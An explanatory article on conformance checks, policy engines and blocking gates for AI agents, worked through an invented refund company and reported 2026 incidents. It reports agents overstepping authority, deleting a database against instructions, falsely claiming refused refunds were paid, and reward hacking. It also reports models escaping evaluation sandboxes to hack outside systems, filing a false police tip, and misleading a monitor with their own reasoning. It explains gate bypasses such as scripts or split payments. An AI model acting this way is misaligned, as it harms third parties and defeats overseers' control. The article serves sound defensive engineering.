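# Runtime conformance checks and blocking gates for AI systems

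## What conformance checks and gates do

A conformance check tests whether a system meets a stated requirement and records the result. A gate blocks a system, a new version of it or a single action until it satisfies a decision rule. Organisations that deploy AI agents use checks to find out whether the running system is still the one they approved, and gates to stop it when certain checks fail. Both existed before AI agents, but they are harder to build for agents because an agent chooses its own steps and may choose different ones when it repeats the same task.

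### The parts of an agent

An agent is an AI model that acts through tools such as databases, email or code, with some freedom to choose its steps. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a model coupled with a "harness", the surrounding software that selects what the model sees, runs its tool calls and stores its records. The model produces text, and some of that text is a tool call, such as a request to pay a customer $40. The harness then runs or refuses the call, and no money moves unless the harness runs it.

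An invented company will serve as the example from here on. It sells household goods online and runs 12 refund agents, which together take 4,000 actions a day. The model in each agent comes from an outside supplier, in a fixed version. The prompt is a page of standing instructions that the model reads before each task. Three tools look up orders, send messages to customers and pay refunds. The agent's permissions let it read any order but pay money only to the card that the customer used. Finally, a policy file holds the company's rules in a form that software can evaluate, among them the rule that a refund above $100 needs a person's approval. (Gourab Basu, an engineer at the software vendor meshIQ, uses a similar rule as an illustration in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*.)

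The company could write the $100 rule into the prompt, the policy file, or both, but other software can enforce the rule only if it is in the policy file.

### Why a written rule does not hold an agent back

A rule in the prompt is part of the model's input. It makes some outputs more likely and others less likely, but it doesn't block a forbidden action if the model generates one anyway. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) makes this argument on conceptual grounds, without experiments. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026) calls relying on such rules "Pretty Please" enforcement and cites a real incident in which a coding agent deleted a production database after clear instructions to change nothing.

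*Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 97 office tasks that an agent can finish only by breaking a rule in an internal document the task points to. Twelve open models broke the rule in 32.2% of runs. The rate rose to 43.6% when the harness told the agent to finish the task and sent it back to work whenever it stopped. In 98.3% of the violations under this pressure, the rule's text had appeared in a tool result before the agent first used a work tool. When the user stated the same rule in the instruction, the rate under the same pressure was 8.5%, so wording and placement do help. The choice of model also matters, since rates for document rules ranged from 1.0% to 89.7%. However, the tasks were designed to force a conflict that may be rare in ordinary work.

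Results for the strongest current models look milder on violations of stated policy. *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (Sadon, Gruenbaum and colleagues, 2026) ran 19 models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, through simulated business systems. Only 13 of 2,304 answered runs contained an action that a stated policy forbade, and almost all of those were attempts at the same prohibited purge of records. A company that issues refunds all day still needs a gate to block such rare violations.

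A gate has to sit where the model's text turns into action. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* argues that the model can affect the world only through software that invokes tools, and so places the control at that boundary, outside both the agent and the tools. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) tested such a gate on a public benchmark that simulates airline and retail customer service. A 26-billion-parameter open model ran with the policy in its prompt, first without the gate and then with a gate that compared each tool call with rules derived from the same policy. Among calls that changed data, the gate cut the share that broke the policy from 66.3% to 2.6% in the airline setting and from 30.8% to 6.9% in retail. The airline agent also made 116 changes instead of 353, without completing fewer tasks.

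Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, added gates to GPT-4.1 agents on the same test bench and found no significant fall in forbidden changes. In the runs that Im traced, the gates rejected valid requests because the summary they relied on left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. A rule needs enforcement outside the model to be binding, but whether it is enforced correctly depends on the rule and the data behind it.

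### Baseline, policy engine and gate

Conformance checks compare the running system with a baseline, which is the approved combination of model version, prompt, tools, permissions and policy. In *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)*, Quessada-Vial (2026) proposes a strict form in which a baseline lists the exact revision of every part, any edit creates a new revision, and nothing observed while the agent runs can alter the list. Without that last condition, the baseline could change to match a system that had drifted, and the checks would miss the drift.

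A policy engine is software outside the model that compares a proposed action with written rules and returns a decision. Such engines are already on the market, including one that AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced in March. The rules look like short programs, and translating them from prose can introduce small errors. In AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the sample requirement lets a user named John process refunds of $500 or less, but the sample policy permits only amounts below $500, so it wrongly excludes a refund of exactly $500.

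The gate puts the engine's decision into effect. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, write a gate for tool calls as a function:

$$g(\text{tool name}, \text{arguments}, \text{database state}) \rightarrow \{\text{allow}, \text{reject}\}$$

The harness intercepts the call before it runs, and the gate reads the arguments and the current records and applies the rule. If the gate allows the call, the tool runs. If it rejects the call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result and can try something else. The gate always gives the same answer for the same inputs, which can't be guaranteed when a second model judges the call. That answer can still be wrong. One of the four gates that Reddy and colleagues tested was right in only 5% of the cases in which it fired.

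A gate can block only the actions that pass through it. Kaptein and colleagues call compliance "voluntary" when the agent can skip the call to the policy engine, and "enforced" when no action can run without that call. An agent that can write and run its own code may find another route to the payment system, and they treat that as an open problem.

Most of these practices predate AI. Security devices have long tested themselves at power-on and refused to work if the test failed, and software teams block releases that fail tests. Configuration management, on which Quessada-Vial draws, contributed the baseline and the procedures for changing it and verifying that a system still matches it. Yu and colleagues note that checking every access is an old security principle. Separating the component that decides from the one that enforces, as Baracaldo describes, is another. TechTarget's *How governance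 as code controls AI agent risk* adds a more recent precedent, the practice of describing servers in version-controlled code that automation applies. Conventional software mostly behaves in use as it did in testing, but an agent can match its baseline in every detail and still propose a refund that nobody foresaw, so its individual actions need checks as well as its configuration.

### Three questions for every check

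A conformance check needs a trigger, a definition of failure, and a consequence for failure. *Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a check that specifies all three. Each time the agent runs, software computes a hash of its prompt, a short fingerprint that changes if any character in the prompt changes. The check fails if the hash differs from the registered one. A failure triggers an alert and suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change.

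Each answer can vary independently of the others. Kaptein and colleagues propose a similar comparison, but at the start of a task and over the agent's whole definition instead of the prompt alone. The consequence of a failed check makes the largest practical difference. In one arm of Im's experiment, the software recorded a failed verification and let the change to the database proceed. In another, it blocked any draft that still failed after two attempts at correction. The first is an advisory check, which only records or warns. The second is a blocking check, whose failure stops whatever it guards.

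The definition of failure also has to cover checks that return no result, for example because the register of approved prompts is offline. A system is said to fail closed if it blocks when this happens and to fail open if it continues.

### Evaluation, monitoring and audit

A conformance check tests whether a system kept to a requirement, while a capability evaluation measures how well it can do a task. A system can complete a task and still break a requirement in the same run. Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, gave 13 models tasks that each offered a permitted route and a tempting shortcut outside the agent's authority. For instance, an agent that has to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for background. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of the tasks and overstepped its authority in 57% of the runs. The benchmark is a stress test,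 so the 57% doesn't predict how often agents overstep in ordinary use, but a company that looked only at the completion rate would have missed the overstepping. Looking only at violations can also mislead. In the benchmark by Sadon and colleagues, Amazon's Nova Pro had one of the lowest violation rates but did its task correctly in only 30 of 122 answered runs.

Monitoring tracks what a system does over time. If someone changes one line of a refund agent's prompt, software that records only behaviour will not record the edit, as *KYA* (2026), a design for a trust layer around agents, points out. The agent may handle hundreds of tickets before a chart of refund totals looks odd. A conformance check finds the edit at the first comparison. The check in *KYA* covers 18 configuration fields, including the prompt, the tools and the model, but the design excludes changes in behaviour on the model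 supplier's side. If the supplier alters the model without changing its name, every field still matches, and the chart of refund totals is the better way to detect the change.

An audit is slower and broader than a conformance check or a gate, and an authorised person starts it. A program that reads the day's log each night and lists refunds above $100 that lack an approval is a borderline case. It is a conformance check because it tests a fixed requirement and records the result. It cannot be a gate for those refunds because the money has already been paid. It is not an audit either, because an auditor with the same list might also ask whether the approvers read what they approve, or whether $100 is a sensible limit. Sometimes an organisation can only check logs afterwards. Kaptein and colleagues observe this of agent services that are run by another firm and provide logs but no way to intercept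 actions.

### A working day with twelve refund agents

At 7:55 the invented company's control software computes a fingerprint of each agent's running configuration and compares it with the approved baseline. Eleven fingerprints match, but agent 7's does not, because a colleague added a sentence to its prompt the evening before to make its replies friendlier. The sentence may be harmless, but nobody approved it, so agent 7 stays idle when the others start at 8:00. An engineer restores the approved prompt, and agent 7 passes a second check and starts at 8:20.

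From then on, every tool call goes to the policy engine before the harness runs it. Most of the day's 4,000 actions only look up an order or send a message, and the engine allows them. It also allows refunds of $40 and of exactly $100, because the rule covers only refunds above $100.

At 14:10, agent 4 takes up a complaint about a coffee machine that arrived broken and proposes a $180 refund. The policy engine reads the amount, looks for an approval for this order and finds none. The gate holds the call before it reaches the payment system. Only this action halts, and agent 4 moves on to its next customer. Meanwhile, the software escalates the decision by passing the request to a team leader with authority to decide. The request shows the order, the amount, the customer's photograph and the rule that stopped the payment.

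The customer also needs an answer, and the gate on payments does not prevent a false one. In tests by Sadon and colleagues, a gateway refused nearly every change and told the model so. The most common violation was a false claim, which occurred in 290 of the 2,304 answered runs. Typically, the model told a customer or colleague that the refused change had gone through. The company therefore also checks outgoing messages, and a message that announces a refund fails if the payment system has no record of one. Agent 4 writes that the refund is awaiting approval, so its message passes the check and goes out.

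The team leader opens the request at 14:35, sees that the machine cost $180 and approves the refund. The approval names the order, the card and the amount, and it expires that evening. Agent 4 proposes the refund again, the policy engine finds the matching approval, and the payment goes through. If the agent had asked for $190 the second time, the gate would have held the call again. The second attempt passes the check because the rule requires a person's approval and the refund now has one. The approval is therefore not a waiver, which is a recorded, time-limited permission to proceed despite a failed check.

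## Startup checks, event-triggered checks and operator-initiated audits

The invented company compared its agents' fingerprints at 7:55, before the agents started work. Its policy engine examined a refund at 14:10 because agent 4 had just proposed it. An auditor would have to go through a month of records to learn whether the team leaders read the requests they approve.

A startup check is fast and must pass before a system begins work. An event-triggered check runs when a defined event occurs, such as a tool call, a version change or the arrival of a new agent. An operator-initiated audit runs when an authorised person decides to hold one. A fourth kind, the scheduled check, runs at a set interval, such as every hour or every month, whether or not anything has happened.

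### Where a check belongs

A startup check has to be quick because nothing after it can begin until it finishes. Comparing 12 fingerprints takes less than a second, but people may need several days to review last month's 120,000 actions and work out why the unusual ones happened. That review can't run at startup because the agents can't stay idle that long.

Results also go out of date at different speeds. A prompt's fingerprint stays valid until somebody edits the prompt, so the comparison only needs repeating after an edit. Whether an order has already been refunded can change within a minute. A startup check of refund status would be fast enough, but its result would soon be out of date, so the company has to check each payment as it comes.

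Determinism is easier to overlook. A fingerprint comparison gives the same answer every time, but an agent may handle the same complaint differently on two mornings. Suppose the company sends each agent 20 test complaints each morning before work starts and blocks any agent that breaks a refund rule. An agent that breaks the rule in 1% of cases passes all 20 tests with probability $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. The company would need 299 tests per agent for a 95% chance of seeing even one violation. The tests would also block sound agents. If a sound agent has a 0.5% chance of failing each test, because of an odd phrase or a grading mistake, the 240 tests for 12 agents will block at least one sound agent on about 70% of mornings. Staff would soon start letting failed agents through without investigating. Behaviour tests work better in large numbers and at other times of day, when a team can compare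 failure rates instead of reacting to single failures.

The last consideration is how much harm could occur before the next check. A monthly review is soon enough to catch a clumsy greeting, but a permission that lets an agent pay refunds to any card should be checked sooner because the money may be gone within minutes.

A check belongs at startup if it is fast and deterministic and tests something that should hold for the whole session. It belongs at an event if that event can change the result, or if a single failure between checks could cause irreversible harm. It belongs in an audit if it takes hours, needs human judgement or measures a rate over many runs. Some checks belong in two places. For example, the company should compare fingerprints after every edit and again at startup, in case an edit went unnoticed.

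### SI-6 and SI-7(1)

These triggers are much older than AI agents. The US standards institute NIST catalogues safeguards for all kinds of computer systems in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, which engineers usually call SP 800-53. The catalogue's control SI-6 is for checking that security functions work. An organisation lists the functions to verify and chooses one or more occasions for doing so: at transitions such as startup, restart, shutdown and abort, on the command of a user with the appropriate privilege, or at a set interval. It also names who is alerted when a test fails, and decides whether the system then shuts down, restarts or does something else.

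The refund company's payment gate is a security function. An SI-6 test might submit a mock refund of $101 without an approval and confirm that the gate holds it, then submit one of $40 and confirm that it passes. A fingerprint comparison can't replace this test, because every file may match even when the gate has lost its connection to the payment system. The same catalogue describes a similar test for malware protection, in which staff introduce code they know is harmless and confirm that the software detects and reports it.

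SI-7(1) covers checks for unauthorised changes to software, firmware or information. An organisation can choose to run them at startup, at other transitions or security-relevant events, or at a set interval. Security-relevant events include installing new software and learning of a new threat. SI-7(1) adds the event trigger that SI-6 lacks, but only SI-6 mentions an operator's command. Both controls let an organisation select "one or more" of the listed options, so one that selected only the operator's command under SI-6 would verify nothing until somebody gave the command.

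FedRAMP, the US programme that authorises cloud services for federal agencies, has at some point limited that discretion. Cloudaware's *SI-6 Security and Privacy Function Verification (M)(H)* and myctrl.tools, two third-party copies of the requirements, both list verification for SI-6 at startup or restart and at least monthly, with alerts to system administrators and security personnel. Cloudaware's copy also retains verification at a privileged user's command. However, FedRAMP's *System and Information Integrity (SI)*, which uses catalogue data from May 2026, lists no FedRAMP-assigned values for SI-6 or SI-7(1). The monthly minimum appears to have lapsed, which would let each cloud provider choose the interval. Both controls still apply in the programme's classes C and D, but not in class B.

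### Self-tests in cryptographic modules

FIPS 140-3, the US standard for cryptographic modules, groups a module's self-tests by what triggers them. A cryptographic module is a device or software library that encrypts data and holds keys. The standard dates from 2019 and adopts the international standard ISO/IEC 19790.

Pre-operational self-tests run after power-on and before the module outputs any data. The main one is an integrity test, in which the module either computes a cryptographic check value over its own software and compares it with a stored value, or verifies a digital signature. If the module can pass data through unencrypted, it must also test the mechanism that controls this bypass.

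The module runs conditional self-tests when particular events occur. Before using an encryption algorithm for the first time, it runs the algorithm on a known input and compares the output with a stored answer. After generating a pair of keys, it confirms that the two work together. Before accepting new software, it verifies where the software came from. FIPS 140-2, the previous version of the standard, required the algorithm tests at power-up, while FIPS 140-3 lets the module delay them until just before first use. A module with many algorithms can therefore start faster without using an untested one.

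Periodic self-tests repeat these tests later. At security levels 1 and 2, an operator must be able to start them on demand, for example by restarting the module. At levels 3 and 4, the module must also repeat them automatically at a defined interval.

A module that fails a self-test enters an error state. It signals the error, performs no cryptographic operations and outputs no data. It may not use a function that failed until that function passes a repeated test. Some errors require repair before the module can recover.

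Most of this would be easy to copy for the fixed parts of an agent. The software around the model can verify its files at startup and test each tool's gate before the first call. Known-answer tests don't work for the model itself, because they need a function that returns the same output for the same input. A refund complaint may have many acceptable replies, and one good reply is weak evidence that the next will be good.

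### How a passed check decays

A passed check describes the system only at the moment of the check. If an agent passes at 7:55 and someone widens its permissions at 9:00, the recorded result remains "pass" until the next check.

The expected delay follows from a short calculation. Suppose that checks run every $T$ hours, that a fault is equally likely to arise at any moment between two checks, that it persists, and that the next check always finds it. If the fault arises $u$ hours after a check, the delay before detection is $T-u$. Averaged over all values of $u$ from 0 to $T$, this gives

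$$\text{mean delay} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T (T-u)\,du = \frac{T}{2}.$$

The longest possible delay is $T$. Suppose the company's agents work around the clock at an even pace, each taking about 333 actions a day, and one of them develops a fault.

| What triggers the check | Mean delay | Longest delay | Actions by the faulty agent at the mean delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily restart | 12 hours | 1 day | About 167 |
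| Monthly audit (every 30 days) | 15 days | 30 days | About 5,000 |
| The change itself | Running time of the check | Running time of the check | Usually none |

If the fault is in the policy file that all 12 agents share, the figures become 2,000 and 60,000 actions. A check triggered by the change looks far better than either alternative, especially if the new configuration stays inactive until the check has passed. But the check runs only if something reports the change, and an engineer who edits a file directly on the server may bypass the software that does so. A daily comparison would find the edited file, but not a model that its supplier had changed without renaming it.

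The assumptions behind $T/2$ often fail, so the mean delay can be shorter or longer. Many faults appear at a restart, because the system loads its new configuration then, and a startup check finds those immediately. If each check independently finds a fault with probability $p$, the mean delay becomes $T(1/p - 1/2)$, so a monthly audit that notices the problem half the time takes 45 days on average to find it. A person who knows the timetable can also make a forbidden change just after one check and undo it just before the next. Unpredictable timing makes this harder, but completely random checks with the same average gap $T$ double the mean delay to $T$.

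More frequent checks cost more. Let a check cost $c$, let faults arise $\lambda$ times a day, and let each fault do harm worth $h$ for every day it goes unnoticed. If faults are rare compared with checks, the total cost per day is about

$$\frac{c}{T} + \frac{\lambda h T}{2},$$

which is smallest when $T = \sqrt{2c/(\lambda h)}$. Take an audit that costs $1,000 in staff time and a fault that arises every 100 days. If the fault loses $50 a day, the best interval is about 63 days. If it loses $2,000 a day, the interval falls to 10 days. An automated comparison that costs five cents should run about every 11 hours even in the milder case. The formula treats harm as money that builds up steadily, so it is no guide where one bad action would be intolerable. There the check has to come before the action.

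### Evaluations that were not isolated

In 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published an unusually detailed case involving its cybersecurity evaluations, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on a simulated network. The company runs these evaluations without the safeguards that accompany its released models because it wants to measure what the model itself can do, so isolation from the internet is essential.

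On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Two days later, Anthropic began to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that the company searched 141,006 evaluation runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of outside organisations. All three involved environments of Irregular, an evaluation provider. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left access open without either firm's knowledge.

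The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and Anthropic identified all three on 24 July. The delay for the earliest was between 12 and 17 weeks, about the average delay to expect from audits held every six or seven months. Bad news from another company prompted this audit, which was not scheduled. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July hadn't noticed anything either.

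In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, Anthropic's staff found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. These included a fourth incident, from January 2026, which had gone undetected for at least six months. In an assessment dated 9 September, Anthropic explained that the July search had relied on an AI agent to find relevant transcripts. Anthropic then ran a much broader search, in which software scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged, about 2% of the total. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity.

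### What a startup test would have caught

In a simple test of isolation, software inside the environment tries to contact a harmless outside server before the evaluation begins, and the evaluation may start only if the attempt fails. Such a test would probably have stopped all four incidents, since Anthropic believes that none would have occurred in environments with the intended isolation. The July report also lists careful validation of every internet path before the evaluations began as one of the measures that could have helped.

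The test has to run from every machine the model can use, because the misconfiguration affected machines that Claude reached during the exercise. A broken test script would also fail to connect, so staff should first confirm that the script can connect from a machine that does have access. Someone also has to write down the correct result beforehand. Anthropic attributes the open access partly to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompt described an isolated environment, but nobody had compared that description with the network.

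Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic paused its external cybersecurity evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly its internal ones, then resumed them under new practices. By default, evaluations now run in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model's own interface. Evaluators are to verify this configuration before every evaluation.

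Other new checks take too long for that and come before an evaluation's first run. The evaluators have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and try to get out, under close supervision and without internet access. They tell it to stop and report if it succeeds. They also confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. The prompt must state the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, because a misconfiguration can make such claims false.

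A test at startup wouldn't be enough. Each run in the four incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a startup test would miss a connection that opened in the third hour. Anthropic therefore added an event-triggered check that uses a classifier, a model that sorts behaviour into categories, to detect escape attempts and unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags either one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. In the September assessment, Anthropic reports that its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in the incidents. That result comes from tests made after the incidents, so it doesn't show how often the monitors would interrupt legitimate work or miss a new kind of failure.

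A connection test at startup would not have flagged a problem in other incidents from the same months. OpenAI's models escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, so the environment would have looked sealed beforehand. In an incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported on 4 August, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. The institute had deliberately given it internet access, so a connection test would have found only the access that the testers intended. The testers needed a check on what the model did with that access. A boundary can also fail inside a test network. In a later exercise at the institute, a network misconfiguration gave the models a better starting position than the designers had planned, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A test only for outside connections would not reveal that misconfiguration.

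### What only an audit could find

An open connection is a property of the environment, so one good test can reveal it. The harm that followed occurred in only seven runs, and a startup test can't show which runs those were, whom they affected or how long the fault had existed. Before July, Anthropic mostly reviewed its evaluations afterwards, by running automated checks on a sample of transcripts. A random 1% sample has about a 7% chance of including at least one of the seven runs, and a 10% sample has about a 52% chance. If the sample does include one, the reviewer still has to recognise what the transcript shows.

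The full search was possible only because the transcripts existed. *MAS-Lab* (Augé, Grassi and colleagues, 2026) describes a design for multi-agent systems that keeps such records for later checks. A written specification declares every agent, tool and permitted delegation before any code runs. The software rejects anything undeclared and records every tool call and model request. A laboratory layer can later replay those records or inject faults under the same rules. The running example is a trip planner in a fictional city, which is far from a company's live systems, but it shows how one specification can serve as the baseline for every stage of checking.

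The audit also changed Anthropic's explanation of the incidents. In July the company described them as closer to operational failures than model failures, largely because the models treated the internet as simulated in their written reasoning. It then re-ran the models from points in the recorded transcripts, changing the evidence about whether the network was real. Claude Mythos 5 kept taking harmful actions when the simulation became less plausible, and stopped only when the evidence of a real network was unambiguous. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task and that the models had acted recklessly. No test of network settings could have revealed this, and Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release testing did not either.

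Automated reviewers can be misled by the records they read. When Anthropic ran one of its existing after-the-fact monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Removing the model's reasoning and leaving the instructions, tool calls and results raised the figure to about 50%. The model had described the environment as simulated in its reasoning, and the monitor had relied on that description. By contrast, the monitor would probably have missed an incident involving an internal research model if the model hadn't written about the harm it had caused. An auditor would therefore do well to run the review both with and without the reasoning.

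People also discard good evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which its models train, for about a month. During that time, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for problems such as broken tasks or rewards that a model could earn by cheating. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in training longer than they should have.

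Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes further cases found after the scan of 481 million transcripts, which the company considers significantly less severe. In one, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about a homicide to the Philadelphia police on 18 July while working on example tasks. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic discovered this on 28 September, 72 days later, and the police department called the delay unacceptable. The model's instructions ruled out logging in and sharing personal information but did not mention submitting forms, so there would have been no rule to check the submission against. Anthropic has since cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

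All these findings come from the company that ran the evaluations. METR agreed to investigate the four incidents independently, with access to transcripts from outside the period in question and to employees who may share confidential information. The initial agreement ran for eight weeks, with a possible extension. METR (2026) also scanned its own evaluations and by 31 August had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties. METR does not appear to have published findings on the four incidents by early December. Its 5 November report on Anthropic concerns the use of AI in the company's research and is separate from the investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* points out.

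## Checking an agent's actions while it runs

To stop agent 4 from overpaying a customer, the company needs a check that runs after the agent proposes a refund and before any money moves. A startup check can confirm at 7:55 that the agent is running the approved prompt, and an audit may find the overpayment a month later, but neither stops the payment.

### One refund, from proposal to record

Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit (2026), released in April, is one way to build such a check. Microsoft's *Agent OS Policy Engine* (2026), a draft specification from May, is detailed enough to trace agent 4's $180 refund for the broken coffee machine.

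The harness intercepts the proposed call before it runs and sends the policy engine a request with the tool's name and its arguments, which here are the order, the card and the amount.

The engine then checks the rules from highest to lowest priority and stops at the first one that matches. Each rule compares one field with one value and specifies an action, so the company could write its $100 limit as two rules. The first, with the higher priority, allows a refund if a field called "approved" is true. The company's software sets that field by looking for an approval that matches the order, card and amount. The second rule denies any refund above $100. Agent 4 has no approval yet, so the second rule applies and the engine denies the refund.

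The harness doesn't run the tool, and agent 4 receives the reason. The engine records the policy, the matching rule, the decision, the time and a snapshot of the facts it used. When agent 4 tries again at 14:35 with the team leader's approval, the higher rule matches, the payment goes through and the engine adds a second entry.

The order of the rules matters because an approved refund skips every rule with a lower priority, including any that forbids payment to a different card. The draft also requires the engine to treat a condition as false, without raising an error, if it refers to a field that the request lacks. If a software update renamed "amount" to "total", the $100 rule would never match again, and a $5,000 refund would go through because the draft's default action is to allow. It is safer to permit refunds of $100 or less and deny everything else, since a missing field then blocks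 the payment.

### No other route to the tool

These rules protect the company only if refunds can't reach the payment system without going through the policy engine. If agent 4 holds the payment system's key and can run code, it can write a script that pays the customer directly, without sending the policy engine a request. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* says the toolkit doesn't track which keys an agent holds or withdraw them when a task ends. The company should therefore keep the payment key where only the gate can use it.

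The check also has to run where the agent can't alter it. Kaptein and colleagues regard checks inside the agent's own code as self-regulation, because an agent that writes code could in principle get around them. The facts that reach the engine need the same protection, because if the software that supplies them runs in the same process as the agent, a compromised agent could set the "approved" field to true. For high-security uses, Microsoft recommends evaluating the policy in a separate process or signing the fields.

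A gate that intercepts every step an agent takes can still miss a violation, because when the agent writes and runs a script, the gate may register the whole run as a single step, however many payments the script makes. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running the script in a sandbox that submits each operation to the engine separately, but they describe connecting the sandbox to the engine as an open engineering problem.

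### Permitted steps, forbidden sequence

Suppose agent 4 refunds the coffee machine in two payments of $90. Each is below the limit, so a gate that checks one call at a time allows both.

The formal model of Kaptein and colleagues sets out what a gate would need to know to stop this. They write policy number $j$ as a function:

$$\pi_j(A, P_i, s^*, \Sigma) \rightarrow [0,1]$$

$A$ is the agent's identity and registered details. $P_i$ is the agent's path, the list of steps $s_1$ to $s_i$ that it has completed in the current task, each with a type, an input and an output. The proposed step $s^*$ has a type and an input but no output yet. $\Sigma$ is the organisation's shared record of relevant facts about all its agents. The result is the probability that carrying out $s^*$ would violate the policy.

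Ordinary permissions use only the agent's identity and the type of step. A prompt doesn't fit the function at all, because it doesn't evaluate any step. The refund limit can use more or less of this information, with different results:

| Information the policy uses | $180 in one payment | $90 twice by agent 4 in one task | $90 by agent 4, then $90 by agent 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent and type of step | Allows | Allows | Allows |
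| Also the proposed amount | Stops | Allows | Allows |
| Also the agent's earlier steps | Stops | Stops the second | Allows |
| Also the shared record | Stops | Stops the second | Stops the second |

A split refund is a mild case. Kaptein and colleagues are more concerned about data leaks, for example when an agent reads a customer database and then sends an email outside the organisation. Both steps are routine, and only the sequence suggests a leak. Microsoft lists a similar gap in its own toolkit, which doesn't connect individually permitted actions. An agent allowed to read a database and post to the chat service Slack could publish the customer list in a public channel.

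A gate can check each step without rereading the whole path. For the refund limit, it only needs a running total for each order. The shared record is harder to maintain because several agents update it at once. Kyvvu, the company where two of the paper's authors work, has built a policy engine on this model. Its shared record can lag slightly behind events, so two $90 refunds in the same second might both pass even if together they exceed the limit.

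The engine combines the results of all policies into one score:

$$v_i = 1 - \prod_j (1 - \pi_j)$$

This score is the probability that the step violates at least one policy, if the violations are independent. If 20 policies each return a 5% chance of violation, the score is 64%, and the engine may stop a step that no single policy would have stopped. But if all 20 results depend on the same fact, the true risk could be close to 5%.

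Most of the paper's example policies return only 0 or 1, which avoids the problem of calibration. But one policy, on external messages, returns a score based on the most sensitive data the agent has touched. If that data was level 3 on a scale of 4, the score is 0.75, but nobody has shown that 75% of such messages are violations. Kyvvu's software treats the scores as measures of severity. Kaptein and colleagues call the lack of calibration the central open problem, and advise organisations to run a new policy first in a mode that logs its results without acting on them.

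### A rule with a time limit

Some rules depend on the timing of actions as well as their order. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework from researchers at the bank Barclays, expresses such rules as finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and defined events move it between them, so the software needs to store only the current state. In the paper's example, a bank transfer needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds.

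| Current state | Event | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Idle | The agent calls the transfer tool | Pending approval, and the clock starts |
| Pending approval | A manager approves within 60 seconds | Accepted |
| Pending approval | 60 seconds pass without a manager's approval | Violation, which goes to escalation |

If the agent calls the tool at 10:00:00 and a manager approves at 10:00:42, the machine accepts the transfer. If someone who isn't a manager approves instead, the state doesn't change, and the machine reports a violation at 10:01:00.

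The machine starts only when the agent calls the transfer tool. The harness must also hold the transfer while the machine waits if the rule is to work as a gate. Otherwise, the violation will appear a minute after the money has gone. A working version should let each approval cover only one transfer. The time limit also has to give people enough time to approve. The refund company's team leader took 25 minutes to approve the coffee machine, so this rule would have reported a violation.

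Wang and colleagues say late-arriving events can make the system miss violations but never raise a false alarm. Their own example seems to contradict this. If a manager approves after 50 seconds but the record arrives after 70, the approval will look missing.

The test of MI9 covered all six components of the framework, including the state machines, and used 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Language models wrote the scenarios and the logs and graded the results, so the test involved no live agent. MI9 detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% and 68.5% for two combinations of existing tools. However, it blocked only 57.8% of attempts while they were under way. The other two combinations blocked 11.6% and 2.0%.

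### The toolkit's decisions and conformance tests

Microsoft also publishes tests that show whether a policy engine follows the toolkit's specifications. Microsoft's *AGT Conformance* limits an engine to five possible decisions. ALLOW and DENY work as in the refund example, and MODIFY lets a call proceed with changed arguments. STEP_UP and DEFER can both send the decision to a person.

These names haven't settled. The May draft uses allow, deny, audit and block, where "audit" permits an action but logs it for review and "block" means the same as "deny". Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification*, the preview of the policy layer for version 5.0, uses allow, warn, deny, escalate and transform. A harness that doesn't recognise "escalate" might mishandle it, so a company that builds on the toolkit should check which names its version returns.

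The evaluation itself has to be deterministic, so that an auditor can replay a recorded request and confirm the result.

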